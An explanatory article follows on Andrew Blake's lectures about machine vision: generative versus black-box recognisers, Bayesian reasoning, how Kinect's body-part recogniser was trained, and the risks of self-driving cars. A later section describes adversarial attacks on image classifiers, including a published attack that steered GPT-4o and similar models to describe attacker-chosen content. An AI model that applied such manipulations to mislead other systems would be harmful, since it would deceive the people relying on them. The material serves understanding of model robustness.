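# Andrew Blake's public lectures on what machine learning can and cannot do

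## Who Andrew Blake is, and why he says seeing machines need probability

Andrew Blake (born 1956) is a British researcher in computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with getting machines to interpret images. He came to research more or less by accident. In Galanos and Blake (2024), an oral history interview, he recalled working at the Edinburgh electronics firm Ferranti on measuring a helicopter's speed with a camera pointed at the ground. After the project ended, he joined Donald Michie's small research unit at the University of Edinburgh in 1980. Michie, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, wanted somebody in his robotics lab to work on vision and, by Blake's account, knew nothing about it himself. Blake's thesis programs took an hour or more to process a single image. He received his doctorate in 1983, lectured in computer science at Edinburgh, and left in 1987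 for Oxford, where he became a professor. In 1999 he joined Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge because he thought computer vision was finally good enough for a company to sell. He became the laboratory's director in 2010.

From 2015 to 2018 Blake was the first director of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. He then set up Samsung's AI centre in Cambridge, and he also advised the self-driving company FiveAI. Clare Hall's *Andrew Blake*, his college's profile of him, dates the Samsung post to 2018–22. Several of these jobs gave him a commercial interest in what he lectures about. When he told audiences in 2013 and 2014 how well machines could see, he was running a Microsoft laboratory, and many of the successes he showed were Microsoft products. His website, *Professor Andrew Blake AI Consultant*, lists advising the chief executive of Siemens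 from 2015 to 2019, which overlaps with his years at the Turing Institute, and helping start-ups in video-conferencing, self-driving and farming technology. He did not hide these ties. The biography beside *Computer Vision* (2019), the abstract of his lecture on whether to trust seeing machines, names Samsung, FiveAI and Siemens.

The records of his talks are uneven. A few preserve his own words at length. Others consist of an abstract, which shows what he planned to argue and not what he said on the day. The main ones are:

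- February 2013, to the Institution of Engineering and Technology: Blake's *Machines that learn to see* (2013), a 44-minute video behind a login, with a one-sentence summary.
- 23 April 2013, to Microsoft's Machine Learning Summit: Blake's *Plenary 1* (2013), a video with an abstract.
- 4 December 2013, to the Cambridge Centre for Analysis, a mathematics group: Blake's *Machines that See, Powered by Probability* (2013), an abstract.
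- 15 January 2014, to mathematicians meeting in Baltimore: Blake's *Gibbs Lecture*, a set of slides with his own commentary under each, close to a full text.
- 27 May 2016, to Edinburgh's School of Mathematics: an abstract in the University of Edinburgh's *School Whittaker Colloquium by Andrew Blake* (2016).
- 2016, the Blackett Memorial Lecture, to operational researchers: a listener's report, The OR Society's *Blackett 2016* (2016).
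- 8 May 2017, the Lovelace Lecture, free of charge at the Royal Society in London: a video and an abstract from BCS, the British computing society, which announced it in *2017 Lovelace Lecture by Professor Andrew Blake, Alan Turing Institute* (2017).
- 12 July 2017, to researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen: Blake's *Machines that learn to see and move* (2017), an abstract.
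- 1 March 2019, a public lecture in the Darwin College series at Cambridge: the abstract of Blake's *Computer Vision*.
- 24 April 2024, the oral history interview for the University of Edinburgh: a lightly edited transcript.
- 24 January 2025, a lunchtime talk at Cambridge: an abstract in the University of Cambridge's *Self-driving taxis coming to roads near you?* (2025).
- Early 2025, by video link to a symposium at the University of Macau: a press report, Macao News' *Data transparency needed to foster support for self-driving cars* (2025).

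### Recognisers and generative models

Most of these talks centre on a contrast between two ways of building a machine that sees. In the abstract of the Lovelace Lecture, which BCS's *2017 Lovelace lecture* (2017) reproduces, Blake called one of them the empirical recogniser, or black box. (In the Gibbs slides he used the statisticians' word, "discriminative".) Suppose engineers want one that detects pedestrians. They collect many street images, and people label each one according to whether it contains a pedestrian. The recogniser is a formula full of adjustable numbers that start out close to arbitrary. A training program feeds in an image, compares the output with the label, and shifts the numbers slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. It does this over and over across the whole collection. Then the engineers freeze the numbers. After that, the recogniser gives an answer for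 each new image without ever working out what sort of scene could have produced the image. Deep learning, the method behind most recognisers since 2012, uses this procedure with neural networks of many layers.

Blake described an older variant of the recipe, the face detector that Viola and Jones published in 2001 and that camera makers soon adopted. It lays small masks of weights over parts of the image and adds up the brightness under each. Training starts with many random masks and keeps the few most useful for finding faces.

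A generative model calculates an image from a description of what might be in the world. Given a hand in a certain place with the fingers half open, for example, it calculates what the camera would record. To interpret a real image, the program guesses the hand's position and pose, calculates the image that the guess implies, and measures the mismatch between the two images. It then changes the guess a little, keeps the change if the mismatch falls, and repeats this until no small change helps. Blake calls this analysis by synthesis.

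The program cannot feasibly search every conceivable outline, so the model needs information about which shapes are plausible. In the Gibbs slides, Blake showed how to get it from examples. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the main ways in which a large set of hand outlines differ. The first is the opening and closing of the fingers, and the second is mostly movement of the thumb. About a dozen numbers, one for each kind of variation, capture almost all the differences, so the program can search over those numbers instead of all possible curves.

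Both kinds of machine therefore learn from examples, and both depend on the training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of the cases those examples came from. An input lies outside this distribution when the collection contained nothing much like it. If the labelled images showed only people walking unencumbered, for example, a person in a wheelchair or a pedestrian carrying a mattress might fall outside it. The recogniser still produces an answer, because its formula produces one for any image. But training never tested the formula on such inputs, so the answer may be wrong, even when the recogniser gives it high confidence. The obvious remedy is to collect more varied examples. Blake reported that the recogniser in Microsoft's Kinect camera, which had to cover all likely body shapes and poses, needed more than a million labelled examples.

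Generative models have the same weakness in a different place. As Blake put it, the dozen numbers describe only shapes similar to those in the training set, so a hand with a missing finger will fit badly. In principle, the bad fit can at least be detected, because no adjustment removes the mismatch.

### The argument from ambiguity

Blake made his fullest case for probability in the Gibbs Lecture, a series that the American Mathematical Society set up in 1923 to show the public and other academics what mathematics contributes. *Blake's Gibbs Lecture Focus* (Knies, 2014) lists Albert Einstein and John von Neumann among earlier speakers. Blake had given a talk with the same title in Cambridge six weeks before. His abstract for the Gibbs Lecture, in Baltimore, *Machines that See, Powered by Probability* (2014), follows the Cambridge one nearly sentence for sentence. The main omission is a technical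 remark about absorbing noise. The detail below comes from the Gibbs slides, and Blake may have put things differently in Cambridge.

Blake began with how badly the field had underestimated the difficulty of machine vision. In 1966 a group at MIT planned to implement the basics in July and leave the harder extensions for August. One of his slides shows why that failed. A standard program looks for the outline of a hand by detecting sharp changes in brightness. It finds the outline, with a few breaks, but it also finds every shadow, every skin marking and the edges of everything in the background. Brightness alone isn't enough to determine which lines belong to the hand.

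Another slide shows a blurred photograph by the vision researcher Antonio Torralba. It appears to show a man on the telephone with a keyboard and mouse in front of him, but in the sharp version the telephone is a shoe and the mouse is a stapler. Blake thinks, as the psychologist Richard Gregory did, that people see by forming hypotheses and revising them when they get better evidence. He says a machine has to do the same, and that probability, "the calculus of uncertainty", is the tool for it.

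The photograph supports only part of that claim. Someone looking at the blurred version usually sees a telephone, not a 70% chance of one, and later changes their mind. This is good evidence that a seeing machine needs to be able to revise its interpretation, but weaker evidence that it needs to keep several explanations and assign each a probability. The stronger reason for using probabilities is that a machine often has to act before it has a sharp picture.

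Bayes' rule is the formula for those numbers. It gives the posterior probability of an explanation, which is its probability once the evidence is in:

P(explanation | evidence) = P(evidence | explanation) × P(explanation) / P(evidence)

P(explanation) is the prior, the probability of the explanation before anyone looks at the image. P(evidence | explanation) is the likelihood, which measures how well the explanation predicts what the camera recorded. The denominator is the overall probability of that evidence, summed over all the explanations.

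Here is an illustration, with numbers that are not Blake's. A car's camera picks up an ambiguous upright shape at the roadside. Pedestrians are present in 1% of scenes. A shape like this appears in 90% of the scenes that contain a pedestrian and in 5% of those that do not, because of posts, bins and shadows. Out of 10,000 scenes, 100 contain a pedestrian and 90 of those show the shape. The other 9,900 contain no pedestrian, and 495 of them show it anyway. The shape therefore turns up 585 times, 90 of them with a pedestrian:

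P(pedestrian | shape) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

"No pedestrian" is still much more likely to be the right answer. A system that passed on only its best guess would report an empty road, and the car would not slow down.

Whether it should do so depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a needless slowdown is a loss of 1 unit, and keeping speed when a pedestrian is there is a loss of 50 on average, allowing for the fact that most pedestrians near a road never step into it. Slowing down loses 1 unit whether or not a pedestrian is there. Keeping speed has an expected loss of about 0.154 × 50 = 7.7, so the car should slow down. It should do the same whenever the second mistake is more than about 6.5 times as bad as the first. Before the shape appeared, the expected loss from keeping speed was only 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so driving on was right. The shape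 changed what the car should do without changing the most probable description of the scene.

The 15% depends on the figures used to calculate it. On a motorway where pedestrians appear in one scene in a thousand, the same shape gives a posterior of about 1.8%. The expected loss from keeping speed falls to roughly 0.9, so the car should carry on. A system that had learned its prior on motorways would therefore fail to slow for the same shape in town. The training distribution thus includes how often things occur as well as which things occur.

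These arguments for probability don't settle whether the machine should be a generative model, because recognisers can output probabilities too. One recogniser in Blake's slides gives each pixel a probability for each of 20 types of object. A generative model keeps the prior and the likelihood separate, so an engineer can replace the 1% prior when the car leaves town. Training a recogniser mixes the two, so correcting for a new setting takes an extra step.

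### What the mathematicians heard

In Baltimore, Blake again used pedestrians as his running example. He described a Mercedes system that separates possible pedestrians from the background, checks whether they are pedestrians, tracks their movement and then controls the brakes. His mathematics dealt mainly with the first step, where the unknown is a whole outline rather than a yes-or-no answer.

He started from a method that uses no probability at all. It gives every candidate outline a score, the energy E, which is the sum of four terms. Two depend only on the outline, and two measure how poorly the pixels inside and outside it match what the program expects of object and background. The program looks for the outline with the lowest energy. Blake then turned the score into a probability:

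P(outline | image) ∝ exp(−E)

The outline with the lowest energy is now the most probable one. And since the exponential of a sum is a product, the four terms become four factors. The two that ignore the image are the prior, the two that use it are the likelihood, and the whole is Bayes' rule with the bottom line left out. (Physicists know the form exp(−E) from Gibbs's work on heat, hence Blake's remark that it suited the occasion.)

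An engineer can now replace each factor with something learned about the particular object. The prior can use shapes learned from examples, as with the hands. For the likelihood, Blake used the colours typical of object and background. He showed a llama whose coat nearly matches its surroundings. Colour alone failed to separate it from the background, but colour combined with a general preference about shape succeeded. A prior can also cover movement, by making each outline depend on the ones just before it. In one demonstration, a program using a model of body shape tracked a walking figure through heavy noise but lost it when an obstacle came in front. With a prior on how the whole body travels as well as how it changes shape, the program kept track. Blake picked these single demonstrations, so they show that priors can keep a tracker from losing its target, but not how often they do.

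Blake acknowledged that the approach can break down on ambiguous images. These tend to produce a posterior with several peaks, one for each explanation that fits fairly well, and he showed measurements from an image of a hand that had this form. A program that improves its guess in small steps will climb the nearest peak and stay there, even if another is much higher. It then ends up with a single explanation, which the probabilities were supposed to prevent.

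Blake's remedy was to let a recogniser make the first rough estimate directly from the image and have the generative model refine it. He seems to have grown slightly more confident in this approach between the two talks. In the Cambridge abstract he wrote that "perhaps" the most capable systems would come from fusing the two approaches, and in the version at the start of the Gibbs slides he wrote that this "seems likely". He hoped for a single consistent account in terms of probability, but he described what engineers had in 2014 as two separate systems "bolted" together.

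## 2013 to 2017: should machines explain data or learn from more of it?

In April 2013, nine months before he went to Baltimore, Blake gave a plenary at Microsoft's Machine Learning Summit. In the abstract, he asked whether intelligent systems would come to depend on "theories and models" or on "largely amorphous networks" trained on more and more data. He did not answer the question there, but he allowed the field "a bit of cautious celebration" because machines could by then find their way by sight and recognise a variety of things, including human limbs.

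The limbs almost certainly referred to Kinect, the motion-sensing camera that Microsoft launched for its Xbox 360 console in November 2010. Blake returned to Kinect in his 2016 Blackett Memorial Lecture, which had the 2013 question in its title, "Machines that learn: big data or explanatory models?" A programme of the French Académie des sciences lists a talk by him under the same title. The only record of what he said in the Blackett Lecture is a listener's report from The OR Society. According to that report, some of his examples were painful ones from his own career. He had committed himself to a generative model for Kinect, and the modelling was proving difficult when a young researcher showed that a black box could do the job.

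### How Kinect got its recogniser

The young researcher was Jamie Shotton, who had joined Blake's laboratory in June 2008 after a doctorate on programs that label every pixel of a photograph by the object it shows, such as a cow or a tree. On 11 September 2008 Mark Finocchio of the Xbox group e-mailed him unexpectedly. In the message, reproduced in slides from Microsoft (2011), Finocchio mentioned only "an important scenario". The scenario was a game that people play by moving their bodies, with nothing in their hands.

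The Xbox group already had a depth camera, which records how far away each point is instead of its colour, and a prototype program that used it. Shotton tells the story in the University of Cambridge Department of Engineering's *Alumnus Dr Jamie Shotton and the development of Kinect for Xbox 360*. The prototype took the player's position and speed in one frame as given and used them to predict the pose in the next. It compared a computer-graphics body in that pose with the depth image and made small adjustments until the two agreed. This method, called analysis by synthesis, ran smoothly in real time, but the player had to start by standing in a T shape so that the program could lock on. The program typically lost track every five or ten seconds, and it worked well only for people built like the programmer who had designed it.

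Fitzgibbon and Shotton (2011), in *Computer Vision Advances*, explain why the program lost track of the player. It tried only poses close to the one from a thirtieth of a second earlier. A player who moved fast could end up outside that range, and then the next search started from a wrong pose and the errors built up. Blake later warned the mathematicians in Baltimore of much the same weakness.

Blake, Shotton and their colleague Andrew Fitzgibbon began by noting that anyone can see where a person's limbs are in a still photograph. A program that read each frame separately would need no T-pose and could recover immediately from a mistake. The Viola–Jones face detector, which works on single images, suggested that this might be possible for bodies too. The team first compared the whole depth image with a library of bodies in known poses and copied the pose of the closest match, but this produced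 only rough poses. They estimated that poses, shapes and sizes combine into about ten trillion images, and the console could not search a library big enough to give the detail they needed. So Shotton suggested labelling body parts pixel by pixel, as he had labelled cows.

Blake did not expect it to work. In Linn's *Microsoft researcher Jamie Shotton receives MIT Tech Review young innovator honor*, he jokes that his "pivotal contribution" was to tell Shotton so. According to Linn's article, Shotton showed him a prototype "a month or so later". An article from the engineering body IEEE, which tushantverma (2011) reposted as *The Motion Tech Behind Kinect*, says it took about three months. In that article, Blake says he had doubts but told Shotton to try.

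It is less clear whose generative model had failed. Both Shotton's account and the IEEE article attribute the problematic body model to the Xbox group, and neither mentions Blake building another. Blake had worked on probabilistic tracking for years, so he probably did favor that approach, but the listener may have confused this preference with the Xbox group's failed model. Fitzgibbon made a similar admission about himself in a set of slides, writing that he was the one working on body tracking, "yet my algorithms played no part", while Shotton's work on farm animals "turned out to be the key".

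### From depth pixels to a skeleton

The team's 2011 paper, Shotton, Fitzgibbon and colleagues' *Real-Time Human Pose Recognition in Parts from Single Depth Images*, sets out the method. For every pixel on the player, the recogniser calculates the probability that it belongs to each of 31 body parts, such as the left hand or the right knee. It does so through a series of yes-or-no questions, each of which compares the depth at two points near the pixel x:

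f(x) = d(x + u/d(x)) − d(x + v/d(x))

Here d is the depth at a point, and u and v are two offsets, each with a direction and a length. The answer depends on whether f falls below a threshold. Dividing the offsets by the depth at x means that the question compares the same parts of the body at any distance. An offset of 120 units, for example, reaches 60 pixels when the player stands two metres away and 30 pixels at four metres, where the player also looks half as tall. If an offset lands outside the body, the depth there counts as very large. A question with an upward offset therefore gives a large value near the top of the head and a value close to zero further down.

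One such answer gives very little information about which body part a pixel belongs to. But each answer determines the next question, and after at most 20 questions the pixel reaches the end of a branch. The program has stored what proportion of the training pixels that reached the same end belonged to the hand, the knee and so on, and it uses these proportions as its probabilities. The recogniser uses three of these decision trees, each trained on different images, and averages their results.

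The training program chooses the question at each fork. It tries 2,000 random pairs of offsets with 50 thresholds each and keeps the combination that most reduces the uncertainty about body parts, measured as Shannon entropy in bits. If 1,000 training pixels reach a fork, half from hands and half from feet, their entropy is 1 bit. A question that sends all the hands one way and all the feet the other reduces the entropy to zero, a gain of 1 bit. There is no gain if the question sends half of each group each way.

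To turn the labelled pixels into a skeleton, the program finds where the pixels that probably belong to each body part cluster most densely in three-dimensional space. These points lie on the surface of the body, so the program moves each one inwards, by about four centimetres on average, to estimate the position of the joint.

Shotton and colleagues counted a joint as found if the estimate was within ten centimetres of its true position. They scored the results by average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program misses joints or proposes false ones. On 5,000 synthetic images, in poses kept out of the training set, the recogniser scored 0.731. On 8,808 real frames of 15 people it scored 0.914, though that test covered only the head, shoulders, elbows and hands, and the poses were probably less varied. The program reached the 200 frames a second on the Xbox reported in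 the abstract by using a faster way of finding the clusters, which scored 0.677 on the synthetic images. The more accurate version ran at about 50 frames a second on an eight-core desktop computer.

Kinect combined the recogniser with the Xbox engineers' own tracking program, which used the recogniser's joint positions to build a moving skeleton. Blake recommended roughly this combination in Baltimore in 2014, when Kinect had been on sale for three years.

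### Where the million images came from

For his doctoral work, Shotton had needed a few hundred photographs in which somebody had painted every cow pixel one colour and every tree pixel another. Kinect needed about a million images. Painting them by hand at five minutes each would have taken more than 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work, so the team got a computer to draw the images instead.

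The team first recorded about 500,000 frames of actors in motion-capture suits dancing, kicking, running and pretending to drive. Many frames were nearly identical, so the team kept 100,000 poses, each differing from every other by at least five centimetres at some joint. A program then picked a pose at random and applied it to one of 15 body models. It varied the height, weight, clothing, hairstyle and camera position, added camera noise, and calculated the depth image. It also drew the same body with each part in its own colour, which gave every pixel an exact label with almost no extra work. Ordinary photographs would have been much harder to generate, because the program would have had to imitate the colours and textures of skin, hair and cloth, which depth images don't contain.

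The drawing program is a generative model, and Shotton and colleagues refer to "the generative model underlying the synthesis pipeline". The Xbox prototype had used its body model during the game, to search for the player's pose in every frame. The Cambridge team used theirs beforehand, to produce examples from which the recogniser could learn to recover the body from an image. Training took about a day on a cluster of 1,000 processor cores, and after that the console only had to run the trained recogniser.

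Kinect is therefore good evidence that a recogniser can beat a search at interpreting each frame, but poor evidence for favouring data over models, because the team would not have had the data without a good model of bodies. In a later paper from the same project, *Efficient Human Pose Estimation from Single Depth Images*, Shotton, Girshick and colleagues call the large synthetic training set "the key" to their methods.

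The recogniser also had the same gaps as the model, because the training images did not contain a pose unless an actor had struck it or something close to it. The team trained a recogniser, looked for the kinds of pose where it did badly, and captured more of them. The Xbox group also took prototype cameras into homes around the world and filmed families pretending to play, to test the program on real people. Some failures remained. The 2011 paper shows one with crossed arms, where the differences in depth are slight, and another with a pose unlike anything in training. In the second case the recogniser's confidence was low enough for it to withhold the bad estimates, so a recogniser can sometimes detect that an input is strange, though this is not guaranteed.

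### Reasons, labels and lorries

The Blackett Lecture included two shorter examples. In 2006 Netflix offered a million dollars for a better way to recommend films, and the team that won in 2009 blended the predictions of many models. The other example was face detection, where the black-box approach was clearly better.

The year before, Blake had told Computing, a trade magazine, that machine learning could be "immensely powerful" and could even be used to predict the future. But its predictions are reliable only within the training distribution and are given without reasons. In the Blackett Lecture, Blake said that organisations increasingly have to show which facts led to a decision, which is difficult with a black box.

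The Kinect recogniser illustrates the difficulty. An engineer can print out all 60 or so questions that led it to label a pixel "left hand", such as whether a point 30 centimetres to one side is at least 12 centimetres further away. Each step is readable, but the list is not an explanation that a player could use or dispute. According to the listener, Blake said that researchers were in some cases using generative models to work out how a classifier had reached its predictions.

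In October 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee recommended a standing commission at the Turing Institute on the social, ethical and legal implications of AI. Sir Alan Wilson, the Institute's chief executive, rather than Blake, sent the letter welcoming the idea, as Tech Monitor reported.

Blake also complained that recognisers need too many examples. The listener reported him as saying that a typical classifier needs a great many cases to learn one thing, and then just as many to learn the next. A small child may need quite a few examples to learn what a car is, but very few more to learn lorries. Learning from so few examples is usually called few-shot learning. Presumably much of what the child has learned about cars also holds for lorries, such as that they have wheels and windows and are still the same thing when seen from behind. The Kinect recogniser could not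 reuse what it had learned in this way. To make it find a dog's legs, the team would have had to synthesise dogs and train it again.

But the complaint was already somewhat out of date for neural networks in 2016. For a couple of years researchers had been reusing networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Such a network turns an image into a long list of numbers, and images of similar things tend to get similar lists. An engineer can freeze the network, run ten photographs of cars and ten of lorries through it, and average the lists for each group. The engineer can then classify a new photograph by checking which average its list is closer to. Twenty labelled photographs may be enough because the network already learned most of what it needed from ImageNet.

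That first stage, called pretraining, has since grown much larger. OpenAI's CLIP (2021) learned from 400 million internet images and their accompanying text. It matched the ImageNet accuracy of a well-known older network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled photographs that network had trained on. Meta's DINOv3 (2025) learned from about 1.7 billion images with no labels or captions, and engineers can adapt it to a new task by training a small addition without changing the main network. Current chatbots that accept images can often learn to recognise a new category from a few pictures in the prompt.

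So machines can now do what Blake's child does with lorries, at least when the new category is close to something in the pretraining data. They can do surprisingly badly when it is not. CLIP had seen few images like the handwritten digits in a standard test, and it read only 88% of them correctly, worse than a simple statistical method working on the raw pixels.

It is harder to say whether the child is more efficient overall, because children have a kind of pretraining too. People shift their gaze about three times a second, so a child who is awake for twelve hours a day takes about 190 million glances by the age of four. That is about half the number of images used to train CLIP and a ninth of the number used for DINOv3, though most of the child's glances fall on the same few rooms. Almost none of the glances come with a label, so Blake was right that learning need not depend on labelling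 everything. But neither CLIP nor DINOv3 can calculate an image from a description of a scene, so neither is a generative model in his sense. On this point, machines improved mainly by learning from more data.

### The forecast of July 2017

By the Lovelace Lecture in May 2017, Blake was more confident about machine vision in general. The abstract BCS published reuses much of the 2013 text but replaces its cautious celebration with the opening "Machine vision works nowadays". It also omits his remark that machine sight was primitive by human or animal standards. Blake credited deep learning with "great strides" and reported "exciting progress" in combining the two approaches, but gave no example. Which approach would dominate was still an open question.

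Two months later, Blake answered the question in the abstract for a talk in Tübingen. Neural networks had taken computing by storm, he wrote, but in the future "AI will need to revisit generative models". He gave four reasons: "system robustness, precision, transparency, and the high cost of labelling data". For machines that perceive, particularly self-driving cars, he added the need for simulators and the need to deal with novel situations. Blake's video listing shows that he had spoken under the same title at a robotics event in London twelve days earlier, so the forecast may be slightly older than the Tübingen talk.

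The abstract does not develop any of these reasons, but Kinect illustrates several. Its synthetic bodies avoided the cost of labels, and the program that drew them was a simulator. Precision to ten centimetres is good enough for a dancing game but useless for following fingers. Shotton's next project, Handpose, aimed to track hands to within millimetres, according to Linn. Fitzgibbon's slides on hand tracking show the laboratory fitting models again, with a program that adjusts the pose of a smooth, hand-shaped surface until it matches the camera data.

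Blake's reasons for using generative models apply at different stages. Engineers who want to use fewer labels or build a simulator need a generative model only during development. The finished car could still run on a recogniser alone, much as the Kinect recogniser ran without the program that drew its training images. But the working system itself needs a generative model to achieve precision like Handpose's, or to provide one form of robustness, in which the machine compares its interpretation with what the camera recorded and detects when the two disagree.

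Novel situations are the hardest case for either use. A simulator can combine familiar things in ways no camera has recorded, such as a pedestrian carrying a mattress across a motorway in fog, and a recogniser trained on the results might then handle the real scene. But somebody has to include mattresses in the simulator first, just as the Kinect team had to send actors back to the studio for poses it had missed. A car with a generative model on board might at least detect that the shape ahead matches none of the objects in the model, and could slow down for that reason alone.

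## 2019 to 2025: can machines be trusted where errors injure people?

On 1 March 2019 Blake gave a public lecture at Cambridge in the Darwin College series, whose theme that year was vision. His abstract opened with the question "Can we trust the judgement of machines that see?" He wrote that people were trusting these machines to check faces at doors, read medical scans, guide robots in surgery and nuclear decommissioning, and now to drive cars.

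Blake gave two reasons for doubt. A neural network passes signals through many stages between input and output, and the signals in the middle are hard to interpret. Its decisions "can often be reversed surprisingly easily" by adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to produce a wrong answer.

A student from the sixth-form college MPW was in the audience. According to MPW's *Artificial Intelligence at Cambridge University* (2019), Blake finished with four challenges: adversarial attacks, connecting vision with language, the number of examples a network needs, and safety-critical systems, whose errors can injure or kill people. Blake's 2021 chapter has the lecture's title and opens with the same question. The index of the book, Fabian, Gibson and colleagues' *Vision*, places the same four topics between pages 190 and 193, but it can't show whether he had changed his mind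 about any of them.

### Why it matters that nobody can read the middle

An engineer can print out every signal in a network, just as the Kinect team could print out every test its recogniser used. But a single signal rarely stands for one thing. The same signal may rise for wheels, clock faces and some kinds of shadow, while the information that a wheel is present is spread over hundreds of other signals.

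This matters all the more because testing alone cannot show that a system is safe enough. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would bring down an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. That is more than 100,000 years, far longer than any manufacturer can test. Engineers instead argue from the design, setting out what each part does, how it can fail, and which other part will catch the failure. That argument is very hard to make for a network whose parts have no function that an engineer can identify.

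People are opaque too, but a driving examiner can rely on the fact that human drivers see in much the same way, and on a century of experience with them. A candidate who stops for a pedestrian in a raincoat will almost certainly stop for one carrying a mattress. A network that passes the same test might have learned something quite different, and adversarial examples are the clearest evidence that this happens.

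### How an invisible change flips the answer

An attacker can run a network's training calculation in reverse, keeping its adjustable numbers fixed and changing an image's pixels to increase the error.

A very simple recogniser, with invented weights, shows why tiny changes are enough. It multiplies each value in the image by a weight and adds up the results. A positive total means "panda" and a negative one means "gibbon". A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 values, three for each pixel. Suppose that every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and that the attacker changes each value by 1/255 of the full range, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. The attacker lowers the values with positive weights and raises the others, so every change pushes the total down:

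150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

In many recognisers, the total is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a shift of 5.9 changes the odds by a factor of about 366. Odds of 20 to 1 in favour of a panda become about 18 to 1 in favour of a gibbon. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by only about 0.015. A recogniser can therefore work well with ordinary camera noise and still fail when somebody chooses the noise.

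A deep network is more complicated than one big sum, but it often behaves much like one when a given image changes slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). In their best-known demonstration, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they added a pattern too faint for a person to notice, the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. They also made larger changes to images of handwritten digits, and a network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. Including altered images in the training reduced this error rate to 17.9%.

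Training on attacked images is still the main defence, and it has improved slowly. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Laws and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) reached a then-record 74% accuracy on a standard set of tiny photographs under a strong battery of attacks. They estimated that people would level off at about 90% on such images, because some of the alterations change what the picture shows.

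Such attacks have also worked on larger commercial models. By the student's account, Blake described an attacker who knows how the network classifies. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that does not require that knowledge. The researchers used freely available networks to work out how to alter the images, then showed them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1, whose internals they could not see. More than 90% of the attacks made the model describe something the researchers had chosen. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so we cannot tell from this result how its current ones would do.

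Attacks on physical objects are harder. The student reported that Blake also mentioned an attacker sticking paper onto an object. In a 2018 experiment by Eykholt and colleagues, black and white stickers on a stop sign fooled a research classifier in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. But in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published attacks on cars that people can buy. Some worked every time against a particular system, but they did not carry over well to others, and overall success was much lower than the earlier research suggested. One reason is that many of these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its position, so stickers that hide a sign have to work in every frame.

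Somebody who wants to cause a crash also has easier options, such as stealing the sign. Adversarial examples therefore matter on the roads mainly as evidence that a network can fail in ways that its ordinary test score doesn't reveal. They are a more practical threat to software that accepts images from strangers, because an attacker can try repeatedly with almost no effort.

### Putting a number on a path

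Blake had already worked on what a car should do when it can't be sure of what it sees. With colleagues at FiveAI, the British self-driving company he advised, he published a way to calculate the risk of collision (Blake, Bordallo and colleagues, 2018). *FPR* assumes that no path is certain to be free of obstacles, because the perception software only estimates where they are. A car can still compare the risks of different paths, discard the paths whose risk is above a limit, and choose among the rest for comfort or speed.

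Suppose the car is considering a path through a car park. Its body will sweep out an area A along the way. For an obstacle k small enough to count as a point, the perception software supplies a probability density p, spread over the places where the obstacle might be. The chance of hitting it is the share of that probability which lies inside A:

P(k) = ∫ p(r) dr, taken over A

If the position errors are independent, the exact chance of hitting at least one of several obstacles is 1 − (1 − P(1))(1 − P(2))…. The team instead used the sum P(1) + P(2) + …, which is never smaller than the exact figure and is very close to it when the risks are low. For example, with 35 parked cars and a risk of 0.1% from each, the sum is 3.5% and the exact figure is 3.44%.

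The sum also saves work, because the program can add the probabilities for all the obstacles into a single map and then total the map over the area that each path sweeps. With 400 paths and 35 obstacles, this takes roughly 435 steps, compared with 14,000 if the program treats every pair of path and obstacle separately.

Real obstacles have a size, so a parked car is in the way if it lies wholly inside the swept area or if its outline crosses the area's edge. The team used two maps to cover these cases, one of filled shapes and one of outlines, each blurred according to how uncertain the positions are. Two closed outlines that cross do so at least twice, so the program halves the number of crossings. Every collision still counts as at least one, and the total remains an upper bound.

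Blake and colleagues tested the method on 240,498 paths through 7,481 traffic scenes seen from above. Its upper bound on the risk was on average 2.7 times the exact risk. After the first path in a scene, each further path took about 10 milliseconds to assess, around a hundred times faster than the exact calculation. Overestimating risk is safer than underestimating it, but a car that overestimates too much may fail to take a gap it could have used.

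The result depends on the accuracy of its input probabilities, and in these tests the team assumed the position errors instead of measuring them on a real detector. Suppose a car passes an obstacle with a metre to spare, and its software reports a standard deviation of 0.3 metres in the obstacle's position. If that figure is correct, the chance that the obstacle is at least a metre closer than estimated is about 1 in 2,300. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 metres, the chance is about 1 in 21. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, therefore matters as much as the geometry.

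The calculation also leaves out obstacles that the detector misses. The paper puts that risk at around one in a thousand for the best detectors of the time. Some paths in its car park example had a calculated risk of one in 100,000 or less, but the real risk could be much higher if the software had missed a car. The method also assumes that obstacles stay close to where they are, and the team left freely moving ones for later work. So a calculation like this can help a car choose between paths, but it can't establish that the car as a whole is safe.

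### "Far harder" than anyone realised

FiveAI had given up its plan to run its own taxis by the time Bosch bought it in 2022. Blake returned to the subject on 24 January 2025 with a lunchtime talk in Cambridge, "Self-driving taxis coming to roads near you?" In the abstract, which the University of Cambridge published, he recalled that a Stanford team had won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. He wrote that the technology had since proved "far harder to bring to commercial reality than anyone realised", though many people had predicted that commercial services were imminent.

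"Anyone" is a little strong, since the roboticist Rodney Brooks was publishing sceptical forecasts with dates attached by January 2018. Otherwise the history supports Blake. He wrote that billions of dollars had gone in and several substantial companies had given up. He did not name them, but Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis six weeks before the talk. That left Google with limited services in California and Arizona, and Baidu in China. Blake suggested that this was perhaps unsurprising, because AI had "no track record in safety critical systems".

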